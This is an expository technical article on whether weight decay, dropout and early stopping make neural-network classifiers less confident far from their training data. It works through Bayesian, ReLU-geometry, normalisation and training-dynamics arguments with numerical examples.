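# Do weight decay, dropout and early stopping make neural networks uncertain far from their training data?

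## What it would mean for a regulariser to encode ignorance

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. A large network can overfit, which means it matches the examples too closely and reproduces chance patterns that do not recur in new data. A regulariser is any change to training meant to reduce overfitting, and weight decay, dropout and early stopping are three standard ones. Practitioners usually judge regularisers by accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data.

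A classifier for photographs of animals will return a probability for every animal even when given a circuit diagram, and nothing in its training examples determines what those probabilities should be. Such an input is called out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different distribution than the training data. On OOD inputs, a cautious model would fall back on an ignorance prior, a flat or wide default prediction for cases on which the data give no information. Weight decay, dropout and early stopping all restrain a network in some way, so it is natural to hope that they also supply this default. Whether they do depends on what each does to the weights, and on how we define "uncertain" and "far".

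### The three regularisers

The simplest training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient ∇f of the loss (a measure of how badly the predictions fit) and moves the weights θ against it: θ ← θ − α∇f(θ), where α is the learning rate. An L2 penalty adds (λ′/2)‖θ‖², a constant times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. The gradient of that term is λ′θ, so the step becomes θ ← θ − α∇f(θ) − αλ′θ. Weight decay shrinks the weights directly, without changing the loss: θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ). The two rules are identical when λ = αλ′, so many people and software libraries use the names interchangeably.

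An L2 penalty is not equivalent to weight decay under Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. Adam divides the penalty's shrinkage too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved that no penalty coefficient reproduces weight decay when an optimiser scales the weights' steps unequally. Their variant, AdamW, applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, so every weight shrinks at the same rate.

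Dropout removes randomly chosen units from a network during training. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) described it as a remedy for overfitting. The common form multiplies a layer's activations by a random mask of zeros and ones and divides the result by 1 − p, where p is the probability of a zero. At p = 0.5, an activation of 3 becomes either 0 or 6, so its average stays at 3. After training, the layer returns its input unchanged, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains. A network trained with dropout is therefore an ordinary deterministic function when people use it, unless they keep the masks on at test time (Monte Carlo dropout).

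Early stopping limits how long a network trains. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which training ends when a score on held-out validation data has not improved for a fixed number of passes, called the patience. The practitioner then keeps the best network seen so far. The amount of regularisation depends a good deal on the patience. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) simulated the rule on 174 language-model runs. With a patience of one evaluation, it missed the lowest validation loss in 79 runs, by up to 0.65 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). With a patience of five, it missed in 2 runs, by at most 0.01 nats.

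None of these rules uses an OOD input. The penalty depends on the weights, the masks act on training examples, and the validation set normally comes from the same distribution as the training set. The rules can therefore affect predictions far from the training data only indirectly, by changing the function the network learns.

Weight decay is the only one of the three that current large language models clearly use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a decay of 0.1 for a model with 552 billion backbone parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the same value for that model's predecessors. The newer model's recipe exempts the biases (constants added to a layer's output), the token embeddings and the prediction head, the layer that produces the final scores. Its learning-rate schedule runs to 45 trillion tokens, and a run planned this way normally continues to the end of its schedule rather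 than stopping early when validation loss starts to rise.

Most pretraining no longer uses dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that large models make about one pass over their training data and barely overfit. In their experiments, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, pretraining without dropout gave lower loss. They still used dropout when fine-tuning over several passes.

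Even weight decay now serves a partly different purpose. In single-pass training, it mainly keeps optimisation stable, according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026). When data are scarce, it again helps prevent overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on only 200 million tokens and found that a weight decay of 3.2 worked best for their largest model, about thirty times the customary 0.1. Results from small, heavily regularised image classifiers may therefore carry over poorly to a language model with mild decay and a final layer exempt from it.

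### Uncertain in what sense, and compared with what

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit z. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the largest of these is the network's confidence. Entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, measures uncertainty using the probabilities of all the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable (2.30 nats for ten classes). A network that predicts a quantity, such as a price, needs a second output to express uncertainty, a variance around the predicted mean, whichever regulariser is used.

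When several networks disagree about an input, their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. Suppose that, for the same picture, one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives "dog" 0.99. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.06 nats, but their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The difference between these entropies measures the disagreement. If both networks had given each label a probability of 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, as happens when the labels themselves are split evenly at random (aleatoric uncertainty). A single network's softmax does not separate these cases. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, mentions a substitute that takes less compute, in which some researchers keep dropout on at test time and treat agreement across many masks as a sign of confidence.

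It also matters what a prediction falls back to. A penalty strong enough to shrink all the weights and biases to zero would make every logit zero, and the softmax would then give the uniform distribution. If the penalty exempts the biases and shrinks only the weights to zero, the biases that minimise cross-entropy (minus the log of the probability given to the correct class) reproduce the class frequencies of the training set. This is the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single best prediction for a model that ignores its input, and the predictions of some trained networks drift towards it on unfamiliar data.

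The two defaults can be very different. If 90% of a scan classifier's training examples are healthy, its OCS gives "healthy" a probability of 90%. The entropy of that answer is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for the uniform answer. A doctor who saw only the confidence would not guess that the network had extracted no information from the scan. The OCS encodes ignorance about this particular input, but it relies on the patients still resembling the training patients, which is often doubtful for an OOD input.

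For numerical predictions, the natural default is a Gaussian at least as wide as the spread of the training targets. Plain squared-error training has no such default, because its optimal constant solution (OCS) is a single number, the average target, rather than a distribution.

"Far from the data" has three meanings that experiments do not always keep apart:

- An input is far in scale when someone multiplies its vector by an ever larger number, so that it leaves the numerical range of the training data altogether.
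- It is far by shift when its content or style is new but its numbers are ordinary, like a pencil sketch given to a photo classifier. Every pixel lies between black and white, as before.
- It lies in a gap when it falls between clusters of training points. With clusters around −3 and 3, the input 0 is in a gap, though it is smaller in magnitude than anything in the training set.

A mechanism that responds to the size of the input could work in the first case but have no effect or the wrong effect in the other two.

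### The L2 penalty as a prior on weights

The best argument for expecting ignorance from a regulariser comes from Bayesian statistics. There one starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights before seeing data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data given the weights. The result, after normalising, is the posterior. Let the loss f be the negative log-likelihood summed over the training examples, and let the prior on each weight be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ′. The negative log of the posterior is then

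f(θ) + (λ′/2)‖θ‖² + constant,

which is exactly the loss with an L2 penalty. Minimising it finds the MAP estimate (for maximum a posteriori), the single most probable setting of the weights. So training with an L2 penalty does begin from a prior. The trouble is in what it keeps.

Linear regression shows this clearly because the whole posterior has a formula. *Deep Insights*, a chapter on dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, derives it for unit-variance noise and a standard normal prior. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in Y, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean (XᵀX + I)⁻¹XᵀY and covariance (XᵀX + I)⁻¹, while the MAP estimate gives only the mean.

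Now suppose there are nine training points, all with the input (1, 0) and the target 2. The posterior for the first weight has mean 1.8 and variance 0.1, with the prior pulling the mean slightly below 2. No example bears on the second weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. At a new input (1, 3), the MAP estimate predicts 1.8, the same as at the training input. The posterior predictive, which averages over all weight settings in proportion to their probability, also has mean 1.8, but its variance is 10.1, compared with 1.1 at the training input. Of that 10.1, the first weight contributes 0.1, the second contributes 9 and noise contributes 1. Both methods use the same prior, but the MAP estimate keeps only the prior's pull towards zero and discards its spread, which is the part that represents ignorance.

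The Bayesian reading is weaker still for real networks trained with AdamW, because its weight decay doesn't correspond to a fixed Gaussian prior. Loshchilov and Hutter show that the decay would match an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each weight if the optimiser's rescaling stayed constant, but Adam changes its rescaling at every step. They also summarise a theory by Aitchison (2018) that treats decay as a belief about how the best weights drift during training. This theory is Bayesian too, but that belief is not a prior over functions.

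The other complication is batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's outputs over each batch. Multiplying that layer's weights by any positive constant then leaves the predictions unchanged, so a preference for small weights does not constrain the function. Decay still improves accuracy in such networks, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) traced the reason in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. They trained an image classifier without decay and, after every epoch (one pass through the data), rescaled its layers to match the weight norms of a second network trained with decay. This closed almost the whole accuracy gap, so nearly all of decay's benefit came from smaller weights making each training step larger relative to the weights. The final layer is an exception because it has no batch normalisation, so the size of its weights affects the size of the logits.

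### A model that does return to its prior

A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel illustrates what it would mean to encode ignorance. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel gives the prior covariance between the values at x and x′, which here is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Before any data, the prediction at every input has mean 0 and variance 1.

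Let there be one training point without noise, at x = 0 with the value 2. The general conditioning formula, which the lecture notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* reproduce, reduces in this case to

mean(x) = 2 exp(−x²/2), variance(x) = 1 − exp(−x²).

| Distance from the training point | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
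| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a distance of 3, the training point has practically no influence, and both the mean and the variance are back at the prior. Someone who has only a point estimate, such as the 0.02 in the column of means, cannot tell whether it reflects strong evidence that the value is near zero or no evidence at all.

The same model is also uncertain in gaps between training points, because the squared exponential kernel is stationary. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) defines a stationary kernel as one that depends only on the difference x − x′. With training points at −3 and 3, the variance at 0 is 0.9998, even though 0 is the input with the smallest magnitude. Shift is harder to handle because two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel, which makes distance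 between raw images a poor guide to which pictures are unfamiliar. The quality of the model's uncertainty therefore depends on the distance that its user supplies.

A network could follow Bayes' rule exactly and still not fall back to a flat answer far from its training data, because that also depends on the prior. *Deep Insights* points out that the squared exponential kernel amounts to a prior belief that uncertainty grows away from the data. The covariance function that corresponds to a certain kind of neural network instead encodes a belief that the mean does not collapse to zero there.

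### Three tests for the evidence

A drop in confidence on OOD inputs is the easiest sign to measure, but it is the weakest evidence that a regulariser encodes ignorance. A network may be less confident on sketches than on photographs because sketches activate its learned features weakly, which can happen with any regulariser or without one.

Testing whether a regulariser causes confidence to fall far from the training data requires training the same network with and without it, or at several strengths, with everything else held fixed. Any difference still needs careful interpretation, because the result of Zhang and colleagues shows that a regulariser can change a network through the effective learning rate without having any influence as a prior.

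To judge whether a regulariser encodes ignorance, we can check whether it changes the order of inputs by confidence, so that unfamiliar inputs that used to rank among the confident ones move down. This is more telling than checking whether confidence falls more far from the training data than near it, which can happen when a regulariser merely shrinks all logits. For example, with two classes, the gap between their logits might be 4 on a familiar input and 1 on an unfamiliar one. Halving both gaps lowers confidence from 0.98 to 0.88 on the familiar input and from 0.73 to 0.62 on the unfamiliar one. The fall is slightly larger on the unfamiliar input, but the network is no better at telling the two inputs apart, because dividing every gap by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

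## Theory of weight decay: what small weights imply away from the data

Weight decay makes weights smaller, which generally gives smaller logits and lower confidence on a given input. But in the most common kind of network, logits grow with the size of the input and weight decay only slows that growth, so it doesn't guarantee that confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data.

### Why confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray

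Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Nearly all the other operations in such a network, including convolutions, are affine, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As long as the same units stay on (have positive input), the network is a single affine function. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is affine.

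Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input x, a ReLU network's confidence at αx tends to 1 as the scaling factor α goes to infinity. This holds provided that no two classes have identical slopes in any of the network's linear regions.

The proof follows the ray from the origin through x. Each region is convex, so a ray that has left a region cannot enter it again. As there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually settle in one of them for good. In that last region the logit of class k at αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the slopes for class k and a_k is a constant. Let m be the class with the largest v_k · x. (Ties occur only for a set of directions with zero volume, hence "almost every".) The confidence is then

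1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠m} exp(−αg_j + c_j)), with g_j = (v_m − v_j) · x and c_j = a_j − a_m.

Every g_j is positive, so every exponential vanishes as α grows, and the confidence tends to 1.

Weight decay affects this formula mainly through g_j. In a ten-layer network without biases, making every weight 10% smaller multiplies the logits by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An input then has to be about 2.9 times larger to reach the same confidence, but confidence still approaches 1 as the input grows, for any positive g_j. Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method that divides all the logits by one constant after training, fails for the same reason, as Hein and colleagues point out.

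They also checked the theorem on networks trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. They scaled up each image of uniform random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN). Decay of this strength therefore does not prevent high confidence on scaled-up noise, but they did not test networks without decay, so the experiment cannot show how much decay raises the factor needed.

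Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images. But when Hein and colleagues projected the enlarged noise back into the valid range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

Some classifiers do become unsure with distance. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), so all its logits go to zero far from the data. The same paper proves that every class probability is within ε of 1/K, for K classes, once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

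r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Smaller weights help a little here, since dividing A by ten shortens the distance to 2.16. But the shape of the bumps is what produces the decline, and it does so for any finite weights.

### A two-point example

The smallest possible classifier shows the trade-off that decay forces. It has one input x, one weight w and two classes, "plus" and "minus", and it gives "plus" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). The training set has a minus at x = −1 and a plus at x = 1. The summed logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) with an L2 penalty is

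2 log(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w².

Setting the derivative to zero gives λw = 2/(1 + e^w), which has one solution for each λ.

| Penalty λ | Weight w | Confidence at x = 1 | Confidence at x = 10 | Input where confidence reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 11.5 |
| 4.05 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 20.9 |

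With λ = 0.2, the classifier is moderately confident at its training points and within one part in ten million of certainty at x = 10. Lowering the confidence at x = 10 to 0.9 requires a penalty about twenty times stronger, which reduces the confidence at the training point x = 1 to 0.55. No value of λ avoids this trade-off, because the logit at 10 is always ten times the logit at 1. Even with the strongest penalty in the table, the classifier is still too confident at inputs above 20.

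The penalty also doesn't change which inputs get higher confidence. For any positive w, confidence increases with an input's distance from zero. An ignorance prior would have to make confidence decrease with distance outside the training range.

The classifier returns 0.5 at x = 0, in the gap between the two points, because the boundary between the classes happens to fall there. If both points had the same label, a fit with a bias term would predict the same probability all the way across the gap.

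### What the penalty charges for

A network with a hidden layer is more flexible than a single weight and could level off outside the data, since one extra ReLU that switches on at x = 2 can cancel the slope from there onwards. Whether training with a penalty favours this depends on how large the penalty is for different functions.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out the cost for networks with one input, one hidden layer and as many units as needed. Each unit contributes a·max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a kink and has slope aw on the other. Doubling w and b while halving a leaves this function unchanged, so the same kink is available at many prices. The penalty (a² + w²)/2 is smallest when |a| = |w|, and it then equals |aw|, the change of slope at the kink. For the network as a whole, the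 smallest penalty that can produce a function f is

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral adds up all the changes of slope. The second term arises because a network made only of ReLUs has to build even a straight line out of kinked pieces, so a line of slope s has a penalty of 2|s|. Neither term depends on how far a line runs, so extending one from x = 1 to x = 1,000 does not increase the penalty.

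This formula settles what a wide ReLU network does with the two training points. If the logit is −s at x = −1 and s at x = 1, the cheapest function costs exactly s. Minimising 2 log(1 + e^(−s)) + λs then gives e^s = 2/λ − 1. With λ = 0.2, s is 2.20 and the confidence at both points is 0.90. A single hidden unit is enough:

f(x) = −2.20 + 2.20 max(0, x + 1).

To the right, the logit reaches 22 at x = 10 and keeps rising. To the left, the unit is off and the logit stays at −2.20, so the confidence is 0.90 at both x = −10 and x = −1,000. The theorem of Hein and colleagues allows for this flat side as an exception, because both classes have the same slope there. Other solutions split the growth between the two sides, because the penalty only requires the two outer slopes to add up to the slope in the middle. Confidence does not fall in any of these solutions as the input moves outwards.

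Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, gave a fuller description for a slightly different network. His network has an extra linear unit that is not penalized, so only bends in the function add to the penalty. He studied the functions that pass through every training point with the smallest penalty, which are roughly those that a very small amount of weight decay would select. Beyond the data on either side, every such function continues the straight line through the nearest two training points.

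Confidence can therefore fall for a while as inputs move away from the data, if the line through the last two points slopes towards zero. Suppose the logit for "plus" is 5 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2, the two outermost points. The line reaches zero at x = 3.5, where the confidence is 50%, and −5 at x = 6, where the network is 99% confident of "minus". Confidence dips near 3.5 only because the extrapolated line crosses the class boundary there, so testing only nearby inputs could wrongly suggest that the network becomes uncertain away from its data.

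In a gap between training points, Hanin's functions either run straight from one neighbour to the next or follow a curve enclosed by the lines through nearby points. They are never steeper than the steepest line between two neighbouring points. So if the true function has slope at most L and the m training points are evenly spaced on the interval from 0 to 1, the error is at most 2L/m anywhere in the interval. The preference for few bends therefore helps accuracy between the points, but it does not signal that a gap is wide.

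Both results leave the biases out of the penalty, and Savarese and colleagues warn that including them would change the analysis substantially. With the bias b included, a kink at position c adds √(1 + c²) times as much to the penalty as the same kink at zero. A kink at x = 10 then adds about ten times as much, so the penalty discourages levelling off far from the origin even more.

With several inputs, the penalty is more complicated. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) expresses it using the Radon transform of a power of the function's Laplacian. The Laplacian measures curvature, and the Radon transform integrates over flat slices of space. An affine function has no curvature in this sense either, however steep it is.

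These results describe the function with the smallest weight penalty, which gradient descent might never find. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore analysed the training process, again with one input and one hidden layer but with the penalty on the biases too. In their main experiment, a network of 200 hidden units learned from four points on a curve that is flat between −1/3 and 1/3 and rises with slope 0.2 on either side. The network fitted the points by about epoch 447, when its units still pointed in many different directions. Weight decay then shrank the units until their sizes levelled off around epoch 16,000. It also prevented an exact fit, and the small remaining error steered the units into two tight groups, each acting like a single unit.

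By epoch 80,000, the learned function was close to the target, whose two arms rise without limit. Weight decay had removed bends, as the penalty formula would suggest, but had not flattened the arms. It also acted so slowly that a run stopped soon after fitting the data would have kept most of its scattered units. The function with the smallest weight penalty may therefore be a poor guide to networks trained for ordinary lengths of time.

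### A penalty strong enough to win

A strong enough penalty stops the logit from growing far from the data, but in the ReLU version of the two-point example, this happens only when the network no longer distinguishes the two training points. For λ below 1, the confidence at those points is 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.9 it is only 0.55, but the logit still has a slope, so the confidence still tends to 1 on at least one side. At λ = 1 the slope is zero, and the network returns 0.5 for every input.

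When the classes are unequal and the bias is not penalised, the constant is different. If we add a free bias b to the one-weight classifier and train it on nine pluses at x = 1 and one minus at x = −1, then as λ goes to infinity, w goes to zero and the loss reduces to 9 log(1 + e^(−b)) + log(1 + e^b). This loss is smallest when the probability of "plus" is 0.9, which is the optimal constant solution (OCS). The classifier predicts this probability at x = 1,000, but also at x = −1, where the only training example is a minus. The regulariser causes the low confidence, but it does so regardless of distance from the data.

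Intermediate strengths of weight decay can make a classifier wrong on its training data while leaving it confident far away. At λ = 1, the solution is w ≈ 1.17 and b ≈ 1.50. The classifier gives "plus" a probability of 0.58 at x = −1, so it misclassifies its only minus example. At x = −10, where it has no examples, it gives "minus" a probability of 0.99996.

### Directions in which the training data never vary

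Some weights have no effect on the training loss, so only weight decay changes them. Xu and colleagues analyze one such case, a hidden unit that is off for every training input. Its contribution shrinks by a factor of e^(−2λt) after training time t. Such a unit could switch on only for new inputs, where it would put an accidental bend in the function. Removing it makes the extrapolation straighter but no less confident.

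The same thing happens to whole directions of the input space. If the two-point classifier has a second input that is zero in all the training data, the gradient of the loss with respect to that input's weight, w₂, is always zero, because w₂ affects the loss only through its product with the input. Each step with learning rate η therefore multiplies w₂ by (1 − ηλ), so after T steps it is (1 − ηλ)^T times its random starting value. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 61% of it is left after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000.

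At the limit w₂ = 0, the input (1, 1000) gets the same logit as the training input (1, 0), even though its second coordinate is a thousand units from any in the training set. For λ = 0.2, that logit is 1.63, which gives a confidence of 0.84. Averaging over weights would keep the prior's spread for w₂, as in the regression example with nine identical inputs, but a single penalised fit discards it.

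This is consistent with the theorem that confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction, because a direction that the network ignores completely is one of the rare exceptions. An input can move very far in such a direction without any change in confidence, but a slight tilt towards a direction that the classifier uses eventually produces certainty. For example, along the almost vertical ray through (0.01, 1), the confidence starts near 0.5 and reaches 0.99 at a scale of about 280.

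Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied training data that lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Training without a penalty leaves the weight components perpendicular to the data at their random initial values. The network then reacts strongly to changes in perpendicular directions, even though these carry no information about the labels. Under the paper's assumptions, a single perpendicular direction is enough to flip the predicted label of any data point, usually with a small change. Adding an L2 penalty multiplies the upper bound on this sensitivity by the same factor, (1 − ηλ)^T. In small experiments with 7 and 25 training points, the penalty moved the decision boundary further from the data in the perpendicular direction. This makes the network more robust, but it doesn't help someone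 who wants a warning about unfamiliar inputs, because the network stops reacting to perpendicular changes instead of reacting to them at random.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proved a general version for fully connected networks with a Gaussian prior on the first layer's weights and biases. If all the training inputs satisfy some linear equation, the MAP estimate ignores any departure from it. For example, many pixels at the edges of MNIST images are black in every image. In MAP networks trained on MNIST, they found that the first-layer weights were close to zero along the directions in which the images varied least, and that noise along the 50 least variable directions hardly affected accuracy. Convolutional networks behave the same way, but the linear equation has to hold for small patches of the image.

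This test measured accuracy rather than confidence, but if the first layer completely cancels a change in the input, the later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the confidence cannot change either. That is desirable when the change is irrelevant, like noise at the edge of a digit. But if a pressure sensor read zero throughout training and suddenly shows a large value, that reading may be the most important fact about the new input, and the penalised network still returns the same confidence as if the sensor had read zero.

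Many directions in real data are nearly constant, though few are exactly so. Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 dimensions for MNIST and 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. In linear regression, an L2 penalty multiplies the fitted weight along each principal direction by S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared training inputs along that direction. With λ = 1, the factor is 0.99 for S = 100 and about 0.01 for S = 0.01. The penalty therefore suppresses the weight along a nearly constant direction almost as much as along a constant one. Deeper layers can similarly discard information when their weight matrices are approximately low-rank, meaning that they pass on only a few directions.

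### Normalisation layers

With batch normalisation, smaller weights no longer mean a smaller slope, because it cancels the scale of a layer's weights. Only the direction of the weight vector then matters, and Zhang and colleagues explain that this direction changes at an effective rate of roughly η/‖θ‖². In their experiments, this rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without weight decay, whereas weight decay kept it roughly constant between the scheduled cuts in the learning rate.

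They also varied which layers received the decay. Most of the gain in accuracy came from applying it to the normalised layers, and applying it to the unnormalised final layer made little difference. A gain in accuracy from decay therefore does not show that the logits have become smaller.

Batch normalisation does not remove the far-field problem. After training, it normally uses fixed averages from the training data, so it is an affine operation and a ReLU network that contains it is still piecewise affine. In such a network, decay can directly lower the slope of the logits only through the final layer and, if the penalty covers them, the normalisation's scale factors. Shrinking the final layer's weights has almost the same effect as temperature scaling. The recipe for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash exempts the prediction head from decay, so decay cannot directly lower the slope through the final layer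 in that model.

Layer normalisation standardises a layer's activations separately for each input, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the first layer has no biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies that layer's activations by ten, and a normalisation straight after it cancels the increase. With biases, the cancellation becomes nearly exact as the input grows. Dividing by the standard deviation also stops the network from being piecewise affine, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not cover it.

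Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network is enough to keep its expected output bounded. The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, and the expectation is over random starting weights. Its main tool is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ(x, x′), a measure of how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. For such a network, the expected output at a new input x is

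Σ_i c_i Θ(x, x_i),

where the sum runs over the training points and the coefficients c_i depend only on the training data.

Without layer normalisation, the kernel of a ReLU network grows with the size of x, and Ziomek and colleagues show that for some training sets the expected output grows without limit too. With one layer normalisation, Θ(x, x) never exceeds a constant C. Since |Θ(x, x′)| is at most √(Θ(x, x)Θ(x′, x′)), every term in the sum is bounded, which bounds the output without relying on weight decay.

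The guarantee depends on gradient descent from a standard random start. The paper also shows that some weight settings fit the training data just as well but give arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation. In experiments with finite networks of two hidden layers, the version without normalisation continued the local trend beyond the data, while the versions with it soon levelled off.

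Levelling off can improve predictions. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins, using proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance in the larger proteins, compared with 31% for the network without it. On proteins in the training size range, the difference was only one or two percentage points. They caution that a stable extrapolation may still be wrong, since some quantities do keep rising.

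Bounding a network's output also does not make it uncertain. A regression network still outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty. In a classifier, if the gap between two logits levels off at 5, the confidence levels off at 0.993 however far the input goes. The two-point example shows the same problem if we divide each input by its absolute value, as a simple stand-in for layer normalisation. The training points −1 and 1 are unchanged, so w is still 1.63 for λ = 0.2. The confidence is now 0.84 at both x = 10 and x = 1,000, which is far better than near-certainty. But the division removes all information about distance, so the classifier cannot be less confident on these inputs than on its training data.

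Weight decay can limit confidence directly when layer normalisation comes immediately before the final layer. A standardised vector of n activations has length at most √n, so the gap between the logits of classes k and j is at most √n‖w_k − w_j‖, apart from any difference in bias. With 512 activations and a weight difference of length 0.2, the gap is at most about 4.5, which limits confidence in a two-class problem to about 0.99. Stronger decay on the final layer lowers this limit, but the limit is the same for training images and for inputs unlike anything in the training set.

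## Theory of early stopping: confidence as a function of training time

Early stopping limits a classifier's confidence by giving its weights less time to grow. This matters a great deal with cross-entropy loss, because on many training sets the weights would otherwise grow indefinitely. The stopping time therefore sets the general level of confidence, but the architecture and initial weights largely determine how the classifier behaves far from its training data.

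### Why the weights never stop growing

A training set is linearly separable if some linear classifier labels every example correctly. If a weight vector w does this, doubling w keeps every label correct and moves every logit further to the correct side, so the loss falls. Any further increase in scale lowers the loss again, so no finite w minimises it. Large networks are often in a similar position because they can fit all their training labels.

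Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes on such data without a penalty. After t steps, the weights of a linear classifier are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 on the correct side, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of ŵ is called the max-margin direction, because it keeps the class boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. The length of w thus grows without limit, though only logarithmically, while its direction settles. Lyu and Li (2020) extended the max-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, as *Position* (2026) recounts. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant.

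Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without a penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network grew more confident in its remaining mistakes. They therefore recommend using the validation error rather than the loss to decide when to stop. Following this advice usually means training for longer, which produces a more confident network.

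The weights settle into an approximate direction long before their norm stops mattering. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proved this for linear classifiers with the exponential loss, which resembles the logistic loss on well-classified examples. The weights align approximately with the max-margin direction early in training, but close alignment takes an extremely long time.

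In a two-class linear classifier with no bias, confidence increases with |w · x|, so the ranking of inputs by confidence depends only on the direction of w. Once that direction has settled, more training raises confidence everywhere without changing the ranking, much as temperature scaling would. Stopping earlier can change the ranking because the direction of w is still changing, but no term in the loss favours directions that give lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

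### The two-point example with a stopping time

For the one-weight classifier with a minus at −1 and a plus at 1, the loss without a penalty is 2 log(1 + e^(−w)). Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, moves the weight at the rate

dw/dt = 2/(1 + e^w).

This rate is positive for every w, so the weight never stops growing. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^w and integrating from w = 0 gives

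e^w + w = 2t + 1.

| Stopping time t | Weight w | Confidence at x = 1 | Confidence at x = 10 | Input where confidence reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 20.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 10.4 |
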